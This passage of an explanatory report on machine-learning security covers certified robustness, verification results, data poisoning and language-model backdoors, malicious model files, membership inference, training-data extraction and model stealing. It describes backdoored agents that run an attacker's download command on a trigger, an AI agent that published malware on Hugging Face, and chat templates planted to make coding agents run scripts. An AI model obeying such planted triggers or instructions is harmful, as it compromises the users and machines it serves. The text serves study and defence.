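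Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If the score can move at most K times as far as the input, where K is called a Lipschitz bound, a two-class model with score s has a certified L2 radius of |s|/K. For the linear model K is 3.74, so the input with a score of 0.3 has a radius of 0.08. Multiplying the bounds for separate layers gives a bound for the whole network, but ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024 and a radius too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from operations that never increase distances, so that K is 1. These certificates don't require noisy copies or branching.

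### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The main track of the July 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the scores so the best tool on each set received 100.

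α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Its team had also won in each of the four years to 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT was third with 1,814.

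| Problem set | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
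| Hard cases from certified training | Not stated | 38 of 60 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while the much smaller transformers contain operations that are hard to bound. The α,β-CROWN team also designed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out images that a simpler verifier could easily handle, so results on those sets are not success rates for typical images.

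Verifiers can have bugs too. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the designers of that set had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other sets, while α,β-CROWN received one. Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses rounded numbers. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to produce proofs that other software can check.

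### The best certified accuracies

| Work | Data and model | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | L∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, listed by Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network | L∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
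| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with smoothing | L2, 1 | 57% | 37% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, compared with 75.0% under AutoAttack for the best adversarially trained network described earlier. Clean accuracy differs even more, at 54.8% for the certified network and 95.8% for the adversarially trained one. A developer who needs a proof at this budget must therefore accept a much less accurate classifier.

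The 81.7% looks far better mainly because the budget is small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each color value by about two-thirds of one of its 255 brightness steps. The same network's certified accuracy falls to 55.8% at an L2 budget of 108/255.

Larger models help Lipschitz methods. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. But at a radius of 36/255, their two-billion-parameter network scored only half a percentage point higher than an earlier one with 86 million parameters that had trained on extra generated images. Smoothing remains stronger at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

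### Where certificates are useful

Certificates work best for small networks with few inputs and a precise safety requirement. One set in the competition contains controllers for systems with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, so the proof does not depend on an arbitrary small budget. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Such a proof does not protect the real system if the equations used to describe its motion are wrong.

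Aerospace companies have similar uses. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. Some of the requirements limit the estimate for given ranges of sensor readings. Several tools solved all 62 problems.

Tabular models can also suit certificates, because each field has a clear meaning and range. The bank in the earlier example might want to prove that its classifier would decline a certain stolen-card payment at any amount from €100 to €600. If the classifier is a single decision tree, a program can list every leaf that the payment could reach as the amount varies. The proof is complete if all of those leaves are labelled "decline". If one is labelled "approve", the bank has found a gap that the fraud ring could use. With hundreds of trees, the combinations multiply and the program needs bounds and branching, as it does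 for a neural network.

### Artificial budgets and high costs

Critics object that real attackers do not limit themselves to small L∞ or L2 changes. A certificate for barely visible pixel changes does not cover a sticker on a road sign. Researchers can certify other kinds of change, and *CertMask* (2025) does so for square patches covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture. But the size limit can be unrealistic even when the kind of change is realistic. For example, one competition set covers camera movement, with ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

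Robustness is even harder to prove for text. Another set in the competition covers small classifiers that take each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

In *Position*, a critique of certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect too much. For example, a deployed smoothed classifier certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration exceeded the budget, the classifier can certify the wrong answer. A certificate also covers only one kind of change, so operators still need the continuous monitoring that NIST argues for with its Gödel-style proof.

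Exact verification can be slow even for modest networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a wide seven-layer CIFAR-10 network on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time for 1,433 of 10,000 test images at a perturbation size of 2/255. The limit was 1,000 seconds per image, so the timeouts alone took about 400 hours.

Verification is much faster for a small controller. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem. The developer can run the verifier before release so that users don't wait for it, but has to run it again whenever the network changes. Smoothing doesn't require repeating this work for a fixed set of inputs, but it has to classify many noisy copies of every new input.

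## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

Adversarial training and certificates protect a model from altered inputs, but neither helps if someone has tampered with the training. In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model to get the wrong answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one photograph, without changing the answers on other inputs. The attacker can instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the wrong answer on any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

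Large data sets also contain many accidental labeling errors. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that neural networks tolerate much of this noise, but that a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can cause specific mistakes. Poisoned examples have more effect because they all push the model the same way, while random errors mostly cancel out.

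For example, the spam filter from earlier gives a message with "prize" and "click" a score of 3.5 and blocks anything above zero. Suppose a spammer gets messages into the training data that contain both words and the rare word "quokka", all labelled as honest mail. Thousands of ordinary messages keep the weights of "prize" and "click" roughly where they were, but no other message contains "quokka". Each poisoned message lowers that word's weight by the learning rate times the probability of spam the filter currently gives the message. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls below −3.5 after about 45 poisoned messages, and adding "quokka" to a message with "prize" and "click" then gets it past the filter.

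Accuracy on ordinary mail hardly changes, because ordinary mail doesn't contain "quokka". Having ten million clean messages instead of ten thousand also makes no difference in a single pass through the data, because a message without "quokka" doesn't change that word's weight.

### A backdoor in an image classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits:

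1. Copy some of the training images.
2. Brighten one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark.
3. Give the copies the label the attacker wants. For example, label every altered 7 as a 1.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error rate on unaltered test images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, while at least 99.9% of images with the bright pixel got the attacker's label. A developer who checks only accuracy on unaltered images would accept any of these networks. The attack needed a lot of poisoned data by later standards, since the smallest share they report is 10% of the training set.

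They also poisoned a road-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoned data. A real Post-it note on a real stop sign also triggered the error. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance and doesn't have to compute a pattern that fools the model, as someone designing an adversarial sticker does.

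The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. An unpoisoned detector retrained the same way lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

### The price of poisoning web data

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the training. Carlini and colleagues asked how an outsider could get poisoned examples into a data set collected from the web. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When one of the listed domains expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption.

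At 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. To test a smaller attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The images came from domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label, an example of targeted poisoning.

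They also bought expired domains that appeared in ten data sets and logged the visitors. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it and a program copies the articles into each snapshot in a predictable order. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts the page within the hour. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Edit limits and account bans would lower the real figure.

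### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, as many researchers had assumed. That would make large models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text.

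The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (word pieces). The team wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a number that is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50.

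The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of 260 billion training tokens. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with fine-tuning when they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

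This backdoor is very narrow, since it only produces gibberish, which may annoy users but doesn't steal anything. The team tested the 72 models straight after pretraining, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model.

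### What later studies found

An attacker still has to get 250 documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through comments on web pages. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters of an open data set. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. A program could do that, although the researchers posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection might block many of the comments.

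Graf and colleagues also trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text praised one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created a more dangerous backdoor that lasted better. They also poisoned 0.1% of the training data, about 500,000 documents, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path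 containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker planting it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. A reliable backdoor of this kind therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents.

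Oddly, fine-tuning removed most of the planted opinion but left the planted command. This may be because training an assistant to give balanced answers affects every comparison of companies, while clean conversations rarely contain the trigger and so seldom contradict the rule about it.

The number of examples needed in fine-tuning also varies. In an earlier attack that Souly and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. None of those using fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up almost half of the data. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested public models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers, and found that the triggers did not work reliably, perhaps because there were too few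 examples.

### Defences before and during training

A developer can begin by recording where each item of data came from and checking that it has not changed. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If a data set's maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, the download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six of the data sets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with such hashes.

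The check discards usable pictures, because harmless changes also alter the hash. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A hash also can't show whether a picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back while trusted editors undo vandalism. They estimate that editors revert half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The wider web has no such editors, so Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

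Filters search the data itself for poisoned examples. The spectral-signature method, which *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, runs each example through a trained network and removes those whose internal values are outliers in a suspicious direction. This works only if the poison produces unusual internal values. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used the word "tank" as a trigger in a set of fashion images and captions. A filter based on similarity scores could not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, because their scores largely overlapped.

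Searching for the trigger may also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) taught language models a secret that never appears in the training text, using less than 0.005% of the tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

Robust training is meant to limit the damage from any poison that remains. One method splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 40 of 51 models call a sign "stop" and 11 call it "speed limit". Each poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on it, so 14 poisoned examples can at worst reduce the vote to 26 against 25, which leaves the answer unchanged. This guarantee is called a certificate against poisoning. But each model is less accurate because it sees only a fifty-first of the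 data, and an attacker with 250 documents could corrupt all 51 models.

Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. It weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the command-running backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model was about as strong after three stages of clean training as after the first.

### Finding and removing a backdoor afterwards

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest change, for each class, that makes the model assign images of every other class to that class. A clean digit classifier needs a large change for every class, but a backdoored one might need only a single bright pixel for one class, which reveals the backdoor. A large trigger, or one that varies from image to image, is harder to find this way.

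Language models have far too many possible trigger phrases to test them all, so a scanner has to take shortcuts. Its developers need many clean models to find out how often it raises a false alarm. If it raised none on 13 clean models, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence, which would be far too high for someone screening thousands of downloads.

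Pruning is meant to remove the backdoor from the network. Gu and colleagues noticed neurons in their road-sign detector that were active only when the sticker was present. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest. An attacker who expects this can put the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use. In the models that *LLM Forensics* examined, disrupting the whole pathway that carried the trigger could also damage normal abilities.

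Adaptive attackers are as much of a problem here as for defences against adversarial examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads part of the trigger directly from a model's parameters. The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker trained the model with a penalty designed to defeat the method, the method's rule for choosing the top candidate failed, although traces of the trigger remained in the parameters. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences have been tested only at low poisoning rates, typically 5% or less. An attacker who trains and publishes a model can poison as much of its training data as they like.

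Testing the finished model with ordinary questions won't reveal a backdoor unless a question happens to include the trigger. Some newer tests can narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model with a trigger based on the word "deployment". The method put several prompts about deployment at the top of its list, but none set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to guess the exact wording. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for auditors who have neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, which is usual when the model was downloaded. It assumes that they know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

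All of these methods can miss a backdoor, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This works whatever the trigger is, as long as the check recognises the harmful command.

### The model file as a way in

A model file can also run malicious code on the computer that opens it, even if the training was clean. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call any function, so loading a pickle file from a stranger is as risky as running a stranger's program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the parameters and a short description of their names, types and shapes.

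Storing a model's parameters in a safe format doesn't protect against malicious code in the other files that come with them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that an AI agent published on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing platform, on 24 November 2026. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with "trust_remote_code" switched on would have run that code before the program read any parameters. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. The agent had leaked its own keys while testing, and investigators found no other victims.

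Another case that month reached more people. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the model's parameters and a chat template, a small script that arranges each prompt before it reaches the model.

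In two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the last parameter, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the program did nothing until 26 November, when the attacker updated the chat template. From then on, the models began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. Templates in the other three models told coding agents to download and run a script. The 2,428 downloads don't show how many computers were infected, because many came before the update and the command still had to run.

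A digital signature would have given limited protection. It lets a user confirm that a file came from the holder of a certain key and has not changed since it was signed. That would expose a tampered copy of a well-known company's model, but these attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed their files too. A signature also does not detect a backdoor that the publisher trained into the parameters. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that such backdoors can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

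A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the data sets, the code and a hash for each file. It helps a company find every system that uses a component once someone discovers a problem, but it cannot show that any component is safe. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found one of the files still available on another platform, Ollama, under a different name and with 173 downloads (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). The hash was identical, so a company that had recorded the hashes of its models could have found that copy as well.

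## Leaks of training data and copying of models

A model that nobody has tampered with can still reveal private information about its training data, and an outsider can copy the model itself by querying it. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise a rare genetic disease from photographs of patients' faces, and lets doctors elsewhere query it. Four kinds of attack would give an attacker different things:

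- Membership inference determines whether a photograph of a certain woman was in the training data. If it was, the attacker learns that she was a patient.
- Data extraction recovers her photograph, or part of it, from the model.
- Model inversion reconstructs a typical face for people with the disease, which may resemble many patients without matching any of them.
- Model extraction copies the classifier and need not reveal anything about the patients.

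Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, which reveals a fact about the whole data set, such as the share of patients from a minority group.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues attacked classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their data sets contained hospital discharge records.

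The simplest membership test uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. But some records are easy, and a model gives them a low loss whether or not it trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore estimate how a model would treat each record in both cases. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) has five steps:

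1. Train many comparison models, called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Include the record in half of the samples.
2. Find the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from the models that trained on the record, and another to the values from the models that did not.
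4. Query the target model and calculate the same value.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, conclude that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the target model gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.98, which converts to 3.9. If the photograph is unusual, the shadow models might average 4 when they trained on it and 1 when they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 65, which is strong evidence of membership. If the photograph is easy, the two averages might be 5 and 4.5. The ratio is then 0.65, so the same probability is weak evidence against membership.

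For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models that took six minutes each to train, or about 26 hours if trained one after another. The same models can be reused for every record in the data set. A version of the attack that needs less computation trains only models that have not seen the record, and finds at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

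An attack that can tell with certainty whether one person in a thousand was in the training data, and gives random answers for everyone else, is right 50.05% of the time, yet it completely exposes that one person. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of training records that an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a very small share of other records (a low false-positive rate).

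On a CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple loss test identified none. Their overall accuracy was closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss test. The loss test is good at recognising records that were not in the training data, because a high loss nearly always means the model was not trained on the record.

This matters most when few of the people tested are members. Suppose an insurer tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were patients at the hospital, and the attacks work as well as they did on CIFAR-10. The loss test does no better than chance at a false-positive rate of 20%, so it flags about 20,000 people, and about 99% of them were never patients. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flags 84 patients and 99 other people, so nearly half of the people it flags were patients.

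### Extracting text from deployed language models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200. They asked the model to keep repeating a single word. After many repetitions, it sometimes switched to unrelated text, a small part of which was copied from its training data. They confirmed this by searching nine terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

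ChatGPT had looked safe in ordinary tests. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already output, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related model with less chat training completed 75%, so chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs exclude the initial jailbreak attempts.

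| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. The attempt to extract a novel published after the models' training failed, as expected.

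A model can also produce a training passage because the words are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written later. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictable text. A model can also give a long passage a probability that is far too high for unseen text but still too low for the passage to appear in any feasible number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues would count that passage as memorised but not as extractable.

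### The dispute over membership tests on language models

Several teams reported membership tests for language models with an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But these teams compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, which a test can tell apart by date and topic. In fairer comparisons, such tests often barely beat guessing.

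Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated whether the tests were too weak or the task too hard. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with up to a billion parameters, to run LiRA properly. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. On the largest model, its AUC was 0.553. When they trained a small model with two passes through half the data, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. These are averages, so a low AUC doesn't rule out a few badly exposed records.

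Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A writer who accuses a developer of training on their text has to show that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer had not used it. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the text, and an outsider cannot retrain the model to check.

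Zhang and colleagues propose planting evidence in advance. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check what probability the model assigns to it. If the real number gets a higher probability than all of 999 random alternatives, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000. The publisher needs access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold. Zhang and colleagues also accept long passages extracted from the model as evidence.

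New membership tests continue to appear, including *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), which acknowledges that training data sets are huge and that text inside and outside them overlaps. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (November 2026) called for different benchmarks. For now, membership tests are most useful to developers, who know what was in the training data and can train comparison models. An outsider's positive result is weak evidence unless it comes from a planted number or a long extracted passage.

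### Recovering part of a model through queries

Four queries were enough to reveal every weight of the three-input linear model in the earlier example. Large language models are much harder to copy exactly, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

That layer turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has many more than h tokens. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so a third query would return only a mixture of the first two results. An attacker can therefore find h by sending random prompts until each new list of scores is a mixture of earlier ones. The attacker can also use these lists to recover the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of the h internal numbers.

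OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used this setting to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, with the same fifth token each time as a reference. Extracting the last layer cost $4 for the ada model, where h was 1,024, and $12 for babbage, where it was 2,048. The researchers also found the h of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the sizes.

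One layer has no obvious practical use by itself, and Carlini and colleagues saw no clear way to extract the layers beneath it. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. For example, making users choose between logit bias and probabilities raises the attack's cost about tenfold.

### Copying through a model's outputs

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities and doesn't need its parameters to copy them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most forbid competitors from distilling their models.

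Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop this.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including those three. According to their joint advisory (2026), the companies shared premium subscriptions, sent requests through resellers that hid who was asking, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. *U.S. Agencies Accuse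 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes) points out that the accusations do not establish how much distillation contributed to Chinese models.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. These defences help less when a company buys records of other customers' conversations, a practice Martindale describes as harder to stop.

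### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect what a model reveals. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the first term fails. Pure differential privacy means that δ is zero. The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training as follows:

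1. Calculate the gradient for each example in a batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy total.
5. Add the step's privacy loss to a running account, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

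Clipping ensures that no example can move the total by more than C, and the noise hides movements of about that size.

If an attacker begins with even odds that a record was in the data, pure differential privacy limits the final odds to e^ε to 1. The attacker can therefore be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain, which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An attacker who begins at 1% can reach only 2.7% at ε = 1, but 97% at ε = 8. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value the formula guarantees almost no protection, although the real leak may be much smaller than this worst case.

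*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, using ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Each update used about 518,000 text sequences because large batches help average out the noise. The researchers tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorised some text.

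VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8% against 71.3%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. The VaultGemma team says its model performs comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

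The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. Under pure differential privacy, seven copies at ε = 2 have a combined ε of 14, which guarantees almost nothing. A secret many people have repeated online is similarly exposed. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent model extraction. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect data the model memorised earlier.

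### Auditing for leaks

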